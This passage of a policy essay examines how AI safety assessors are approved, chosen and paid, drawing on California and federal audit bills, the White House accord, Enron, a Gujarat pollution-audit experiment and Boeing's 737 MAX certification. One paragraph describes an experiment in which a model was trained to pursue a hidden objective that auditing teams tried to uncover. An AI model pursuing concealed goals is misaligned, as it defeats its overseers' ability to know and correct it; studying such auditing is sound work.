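Legislators had considered stronger versions. Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms, based on their detailed plans for reducing risks from the models they certified. A later version, described in an Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis, would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standard, one for compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond it. Amendments in late August removed the commission and its standards. California will therefore approve assessors without having decided what an AI model must achieve to pass.

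AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, since SB 53 requires developers to follow it, but a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability might not.

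To register, an auditor must list the California laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited part of the company within the past 12 months, and no one may negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The law requires the audit team to have the necessary skills but does not provide for examining those skills before registration. The registry must carry a notice that a listing is not a state endorsement.

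Enforcement will depend on people reporting misconduct, which anyone can do through the agency's website. Auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, and can remove an auditor after giving written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Different rules apply to licensed accountants. The law treats them as meeting its independence requirements if they comply with their own professional rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates alleged violations. An accountancy licence is good evidence that someone understands independence and documentation, but little evidence that they can evaluate a frontier model.

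Neither law requires the state to inspect a sample of finished audits, as the PCAOB does, or to repeat some of them, as Medicare's inspectors do. California would learn about a bad audit mainly if an employee complained or the model caused visible harm. Employees may be reluctant to report their own firm, and an incompetent auditor may not know that it missed anything. The agency could reduce this gap through regulation, since AB 1405 lets it adopt rules to carry out the law. The bill also requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, so inspectors would have records to review.

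### Virginia's study and the federal proposals

Virginia has not yet created an approval system. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

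In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most ambitious plan, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under its subtitle on verification, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's passage and undergo an audit twice a year.

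The director of CAISI could license an IVO only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate, meaning that the models it audited would reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defined those levels as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions on that test, because they would have to make a political judgement, such as weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, without an agreed method.

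The draft's rules for revoking a licence were better. The director would have to revoke it if, for example, the IVO departed materially from its plan, lost its independence or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence for approving models that failed to reach the acceptable level, so keeping the licence would depend partly on results. CAISI could order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like Medicare's validation surveys. A repeat audit would reveal most if a different IVO carried it out.

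However, the draft would make IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. TÜV Rheinland had no such protection, and French courts held it liable for negligence towards PIP's patients. Immunity would encourage capable organisations to enter a risky business, but it would leave CAISI, as their supervisor, almost solely responsible for punishing careless audits. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, to cover this supervision and many other tasks.

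It isn't obvious that private assessors should do the job at all. A document about the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal that also relied on private assessors, argues that with only about five frontier labs a government-run system could be faster and more independent. The institute's argument is stronger for the most dangerous capabilities. Medicare relies on private accreditors partly because it has thousands of hospitals to cover, whereas inspecting five companies doesn't require a whole market of assessors. Agility would matter more if audits spread to the many firms that build products on frontier models. But a government tester would need enough skilled staff to keep up with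 new releases, and few agencies can match the labs' salaries.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower limits on state laws. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It was still not law in early December.

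### Audits without approved auditors

Without a federal law, audit requirements and auditor approval are split between states. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits but does not accredit auditors, so these developers can choose one that no public body has examined. California will designate auditors, known as IVOs, but does not require developers to hire them, so even an excellent IVO may struggle to find customers.

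The same few companies operate in both states, so they could close the gap themselves by hiring California-designated IVOs for their Illinois audits. Illinois could also require this. Neither is possible until California designates an IVO.

Software companies' main objection is that state-by-state approval will produce conflicting rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws. In a letter of 25 August to SB 813's sponsor, it called a state system premature, since California had not decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit or what an audit should examine (Business Software Alliance, 2026). The alliance wanted the state to build on international standards and existing accreditation. TechNet, another industry group, pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned of a "growing patchwork" of incompatible best practices. But OpenAI,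 which belongs to the Business Software Alliance, supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Supporters reply that the only current alternative to state rules is no rules. SB 813's sponsor said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law also requires the agency, as far as practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept audits prepared for similar requirements. That should limit duplicate work, although there is plenty of room to disagree about what is "practicable".

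The supporters' argument about timing is stronger. In an earlier letter against AB 1405, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and called for auditors with proper credentials, clear standards and accountability. The Assembly committee's analysis concluded that the lack of a framework for auditors was the main obstacle to requiring audits. If legislators must have approved auditors before they can require audits, but must require audits before they can approve auditors, they will never do either. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is too narrow in scope to solve this problem.

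The trade association has a stronger argument about quality. It pointed out that SB 813 does not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work or independently validated methods. Courts and customers may still read a state designation as a sign of competence, whatever disclaimer the agency publishes.

Accreditors can test competence directly, as happens with medical laboratories. Under American law, laboratories that perform more complex tests must regularly analyse samples whose contents they do not know, and one that keeps failing can lose permission to run the test. An AI accreditor could similarly ask applicants to find a flaw planted in a model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams identified the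 objective. The fourth, which could query the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. California's agency could make a similar exercise part of the application, provided that it gave applicants the access they would have in a real audit and changed the planted flaw each time.

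## Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor that can find a flaw planted in a model may still choose not to report a real one. In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, and before 2002 its managers often chose the auditor too. An auditor that refuses to approve the accounts may lose next year's fee to a more accommodating rival. The investors who rely on the audit usually only ratify the choice of auditor.

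When a developer chooses its own assessor, the assessment can mislead people even if nobody lies. Suppose only one of three honest assessors would consider a borderline AI model safe enough to release. A developer that can sound out all three before hiring will pick that one. Outsiders will then read a favourable opinion without learning that the other two would have objected.

Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in auditing, yet it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Its failure weakens the usual defence of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is that an audit firm will protect its reputation because its opinion is worth paying for only while people believe it.

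### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, given its aggressive accounting. According to an internal email about the meeting, Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year. The partners decided to keep Enron. Soon afterwards Andersen removed Carl Bass, an accounting specialist, from Enron matters after the company complained about him. Bass had objected to some of Enron's transactions. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by more than $500 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after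 its staff had shredded Enron documents and a jury had convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9.3 billion, so the firm could easily have done without it. But the partner who led the audit from Houston had built his career on that one client. An assessor's total income is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on the people who write the opinion.

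Besides creating the PCAOB, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed the relationship between auditors and the listed companies they audit:

- An audit firm may not sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial software, valuations and internal auditing.
- The partner who leads the audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over to someone else after five years.
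- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

Congress left companies paying their own auditors. It required them to change audit partners but not audit firms, and a 2003 study by the Government Accountability Office advised against requiring a change of firm. Since 2016, the European Union, by contrast, has generally required large listed companies to change firms after ten years, with some extensions.

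The evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits is less clear than the Enron story suggests. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between those fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail. They thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. But companies choose their own auditors and decide how much consulting to buy, so studies of this kind can't easily separate the effect of the fees from other differences between companies, as an experiment can.

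### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits the factory three times, measures its pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

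Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover careful measurement. Independent engineers also carried out *backchecks*, visiting a random sample of plants soon after the audit to measure the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed more closely with the backchecks.

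Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from the chimneys), but backchecks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant complying with the rules.

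Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to file such a false reading, which would bring the 29% down to roughly 6%. The same audit firms often worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the cuts coming from the heaviest polluters. If emissions follow a bell curve, a cut that size moves a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile.

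This experiment is the best evidence available that changing who selects and pays an assessor can change both the reports and the conduct of the company being assessed. Its main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so it doesn't show how well random assignment would work without backchecks, or whether paying auditors from a central pool would achieve much if plants still chose them. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

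### The White House accord and its deadlines

AI developers have mostly started with the old arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

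The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

It originally had no dates either. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The Reuters account of the meeting, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names no auditor for any of the six companies.

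The accord doesn't cover assessors' qualifications or conflicts of interest, which leaves room for arrangements that Sarbanes-Oxley would forbid in accounting. In Desai's example, a developer hires a firm to assess safeguards that the firm helped design. The firm could also agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins and to face independent quality review. Disclosure is easy, and the companies could adopt it by the end of the year, but it would reveal a conflict to readers without removing it.

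The board committee is the most promising part of the accord, because it resembles the audit committee in American company law. Mascellino describes a committee that receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. An audit committee also hires the auditor and sets its pay, and the companies could give their new committees those powers without waiting for legislation. Those powers would help less at a company such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

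### The evaluators that Anthropic has chosen

Anthropic was already hiring outside assessors when it signed. On 18 September it announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, testing models and safeguards with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive similar access and that SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, was also evaluating Anthropic's models. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations.

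Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or the government, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Accenture's evaluators still work for a client that can end the contract.

Accenture doesn't need the money. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, which is less than 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. Its other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI services to Accenture's clients. American rules let an accounting firm buy a client's ordinary products but bar it from direct business partnerships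 with that client. An accounting firm with Accenture's ties would probably be ineligible to audit Anthropic's books. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm. It broke away in 2000 and had no part in the Enron audit.)

METR has traditionally declined payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free computing credits. It is funded mainly by donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little reason to fear losing a fee. But the blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because of personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says METR would probably have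 to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, which would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

Similar concerns apply to the wider field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that many of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR, share donors and people. The head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The forum's independence rules for its members, AEF-1, include an employment check. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that this check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

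The job-offer gap seems the most serious, because an offer from a frontier developer could be worth far more to an evaluator than any fee. It's also easy to close, and California did so for registered auditors in AB 1405. Social ties are harder to judge. Few people can evaluate frontier models without having worked alongside the people who build them. Many donors in this field give because AI worries them, which could bias an evaluator towards alarm as easily as towards leniency. Strict rules copied from accounting would exclude some of the most capable evaluators when there are very few.

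### What a small number of clients does to an assessor

A firm that audits company accounts can spread its risk over hundreds of clients, but an assessor that specialises in frontier AI has too few clients to do the same. Suppose one assessor works for all six companies in the accord, charges each the same and has no other income. It spends $90 of every $100 it earns, mostly on salaries that it cannot cut quickly. If it loses one client, its income falls by a sixth, to $83.30, while its costs stay at $90, so a profit of $10 becomes a loss of $6.70.

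Competition makes the problem worse. If three specialists share the six developers equally, each has two clients and loses half its income if one leaves.

The international ethics code for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened when one listed audit client provides more than 15% of its fees. After two years above that level, another accountant must review the audit and the firm must disclose the dependence. After five years, the firm must normally resign. If the same rule applied to a firm that assessed only AI developers, six clients paying equal fees would each exceed the limit. The firm would need at least seven, and there may not be a seventh developer large enough to pay as much.

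An assessor with other income depends less on a developer's fees. Accenture has consulting, and METR has donors. But each source brings its own conflicts, and a diversified firm can still give way to a client, as Andersen did for one that supplied 0.6% of its revenue. Losing a developer's business might not bankrupt such a firm, but it could still harm the employee whose main client is that developer. The firm would therefore also need to rotate its lead evaluators and keep their pay independent of the client's satisfaction. Accounting's five-year rotation would be too slow for AI, since a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

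### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The closest American proposal to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), published the day before the accord. It calls for a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

As in Gujarat, the developer would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. Auditors could not win repeat work by pleasing a developer, because the clearinghouse would assign each job. This would work even with only three or four qualified auditors, as long as developers could not veto an assignment.

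The proposal's weak point is that participation is voluntary. The law required Gujarat's plants to undergo audits, but a careless AI developer could stay out of the clearinghouse or leave after a critical report. The clearinghouse would also depend on a few developers for its funding. If six contributed equally and one withdrew in protest, it would lose a sixth of its budget. The PCAOB doesn't have this problem because the law requires listed companies to pay a fee to support it. A compulsory fee on large frontier developers would be better, though it would need an act of Congress. Developers might still join a voluntary pool if insurers or large customers demanded it.

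Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, want private auditors under government oversight partly because they believe that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That concern also applies to the clearinghouse, because an administration that wanted an easy audit for a favoured company could pressure the officials who assign auditors. Random selection from a published list of qualified auditors, as in Gujarat, would make this interference easier to spot.

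Backchecks are harder to transfer to AI. Two competent engineers who measure the dust from a chimney within a few weeks of each other should get similar numbers. In AI, a second team could repeat a test of hacking ability on a saved copy of the same model, but the result depends heavily on how much time and skill the testers put into drawing out the model's abilities, so two honest teams could disagree. Tying auditors' pay to agreement with the backcheck, as the researchers did in Gujarat's second year, would be risky because an auditor could lose money for finding something the second team had missed.

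Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to measure dust but had reasons to report false numbers, so better incentives made them honest. If an AI assessor overlooks a dangerous ability because nobody yet knows how to test for it, payment from a pool won't help, except by freeing the assessor to say that it doesn't know.

### Access as a form of payment

Even if a developer cannot withhold an evaluator's fee, it can withhold access to the model, the computing power to run it and the internal records that evaluators often need. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not solve this problem, because an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited to examine the next model. Gyges makes a similar point about METR, whose role at Anthropic the company can end at any time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to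 redact some sensitive findings.

For a non-profit whose reputation and donations depend on studying the newest models, losing access to them could be as damaging as losing a client is for a consultancy. A clearinghouse would therefore have to control auditors' access to models as well as their pay. It could, for example, require every participating developer to admit whichever auditor it sends, and publish the name of any developer that refuses.

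Access also means talking to the developer's staff, which can cause conflict, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals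 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since a developer has to protect secrets that could help people misuse or steal its models. But even if its account is entirely accurate, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, because they cannot be sure which answers would get them fired. If they withheld information, the evaluator would not know what it had missed.

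The law addresses part of this problem in financial auditing. Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits a company's executives from coercing, manipulating or misleading its auditor, and protects employees who report suspected fraud to the authorities or to their managers. SB 53 protects some AI workers who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not protect them for telling a private evaluator such as METR. To fill this gap, a developer could agree in writing, before an evaluation starts, which subjects its staff may discuss freely with the evaluator, and promise not to punish them for doing so.

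## When the regulator relies on the company's own experts

An outside evaluator depends on what a company's staff will tell it, but American aviation regulators depend on company staff far more. Under an arrangement called *delegated certification*, they let employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out many of the government's safety checks and make some approval findings on its behalf. American airlines became extremely safe under this arrangement, but it also let dangerous software through on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

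### How an Organization Designation Authorization works

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design by issuing a *type certificate*. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so Congress lets it delegate. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a separate unit of employees who act for the FAA.

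Suppose a manufacturer redesigns the bracket that holds a fuel pipe. Its engineers test the bracket and write up the results. A member of the ODA unit, who may work in the same building, uses the results to decide whether the bracket complies with federal rules. The FAA then reviews the unit's work, more closely where the risk is greater, and issues the certificate if it agrees. The agency is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk items like the bracket and examine new or safety-critical features itself.

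The company pays unit members' salaries, but they answer to the FAA for their delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains. Federal regulations on eCFR also require the company to audit its own unit periodically.

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, but it used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. It created the ODA programme in 2005 and fully introduced it by 2009. Boeing then chose most of its unit members, and its managers handled much of their communication with the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the main congressional investigation of the MAX, found that this arrangement saved the FAA work but made the agency less likely to hear about concerns. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing unit members.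 Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five families of Boeing aircraft.

### How MCAS got through certification

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, because it thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, which can cause a stall (a loss of lift from the wings).

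Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the aircraft towards the ground during a normal flight.

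Engineers grade each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how much protection the system needs. Federal rules don't allow designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That grade made it much easier to justify relying on one sensor.

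Boeing had evidence against that assumption. Under federal guidance, pilots are expected to respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Four unit members knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

The FAA gave Boeing more of the 737 MAX certification work as the project went on. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to the company. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, but later delegated those too.

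Boeing left the FAA, or important parts of it, uninformed about several other matters:

- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member approved. Boeing later told the committee that the meeting had merely decided to keep the name MCAS, but the record shows that it meant to use the name only internally.
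- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser much further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
- In June 2016 a unit member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments, concluded that the design broke no real requirement, and did not pass on the concern.
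- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A unit member knew, but did not tell the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the previous day's flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

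### What the investigations found

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is harsh about both Boeing and the FAA, but the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed with much of it. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's ODA did not ensure its members were adequately independent.

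The same audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. In many cases, unit members broke no rule by staying silent, because they were not required to report such concerns. The FAA took no action against them over the faulty alert, on the grounds that they had followed their approved process. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, objected that the decision could encourage other manufacturers to depart from their approved designs.

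Pressure from the company also contributed. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some unit members raised the right questions about MCAS, but they raised them with colleagues who had a schedule to meet.

FAA engineers might have caught the flaw if the agency had kept the work. An international panel of aviation authorities thought they probably would have, had they known the details. But the panel also found that the FAA's Boeing office had only two technical staff for each aircraft programme, some of them new to the job. If the FAA had taken back every delegated task without hiring more engineers, its staff would not have had time to read the documents they were signing.

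### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, addressed most of the failures in the MCAS case:

- The FAA must approve the people whom a manufacturer selects for its unit. The requirement, in the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, covers anyone selected since 1 January 2022.
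- Supervisors at makers of large aircraft who interfere with a unit member's delegated work, for example through threats, can face civil penalties. Companies may not stop members from talking to the FAA.
- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

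The law also required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its ODA. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish members through their pay or layoff ranking. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

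Boeing kept its ODA but lost the power to issue *airworthiness certificates*, which confirm that each newly built aircraft matches the approved design. The FAA took over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. That October, the inspector general published an audit and, in its title, described the FAA's oversight of Boeing production as "not effective". AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that the FAA had not set criteria for returning delegated authority to the company. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless returned some of that authority, letting Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks.

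The FAA still favours delegating to organisations. Procedures it released in 2025 will eventually replace some individual delegates with ODAs, because the agency considers managing organisations "more efficient", according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026) reports that the agency has also introduced yearly ethics training for unit members. Training is unlikely to help much when a member already knows what to report but fears for their job.

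### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is that the company has the knowledge. An engineer who has worked on an aircraft's controls for ten years knows which tests were difficult and which assumptions are shaky, while a government inspector who sees the final documents may not know what to ask. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason. DOT OIG (2015) noted that a joint government and industry report in 2012 urged the FAA to use ODAs more fully, partly to keep pace with new technology.

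Supporters can also point to the safety record. In the 20 years before the MAX crashes, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

These figures show that extensive delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but they are weaker evidence for the ODA programme itself. Airliners stay in service for decades, so most of the aircraft flying in those years had passed certification under the older system, in which the FAA dealt directly with individual engineers. The record also reflects better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. It doesn't include the MAX crashes, because they happened to foreign airlines.

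Delegation still makes sense for the fuel-pipe bracket. The FAA went wrong by delegating the review of a new system that could override the pilots, while Boeing was still changing the design. This distinction is a problem for delegation in AI, because few parts of a frontier model are as familiar as a bracket. The developer knows the most about its model, as Boeing did about its plane, but much of what needs checking is new to the developer too.

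### Public testing of AI and the independence of CAISSI

AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own models, but no regulator has delegated this work to them. A Boeing unit member makes findings for an agency that can refuse a certificate, while a tester at an AI developer usually works for managers who can release the model whatever the tester finds. Outside assessments only partly make up for this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

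The American government does its own testing through the Commerce Department's CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least 20 times that $10 million on their evaluation partnership. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since.

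Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement said that President Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. An official had been more direct in October, when the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders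 closer to where the White House makes AI decisions, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

That reason is plausible, and testers are of little use if nobody in power listens to them. But the centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and Congress was asking why in August. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement changes what the centre finds or only who hears about it first. The White House could answer much of the criticism by letting the centre publish its results on a fixed schedule, with only dangerous details removed.

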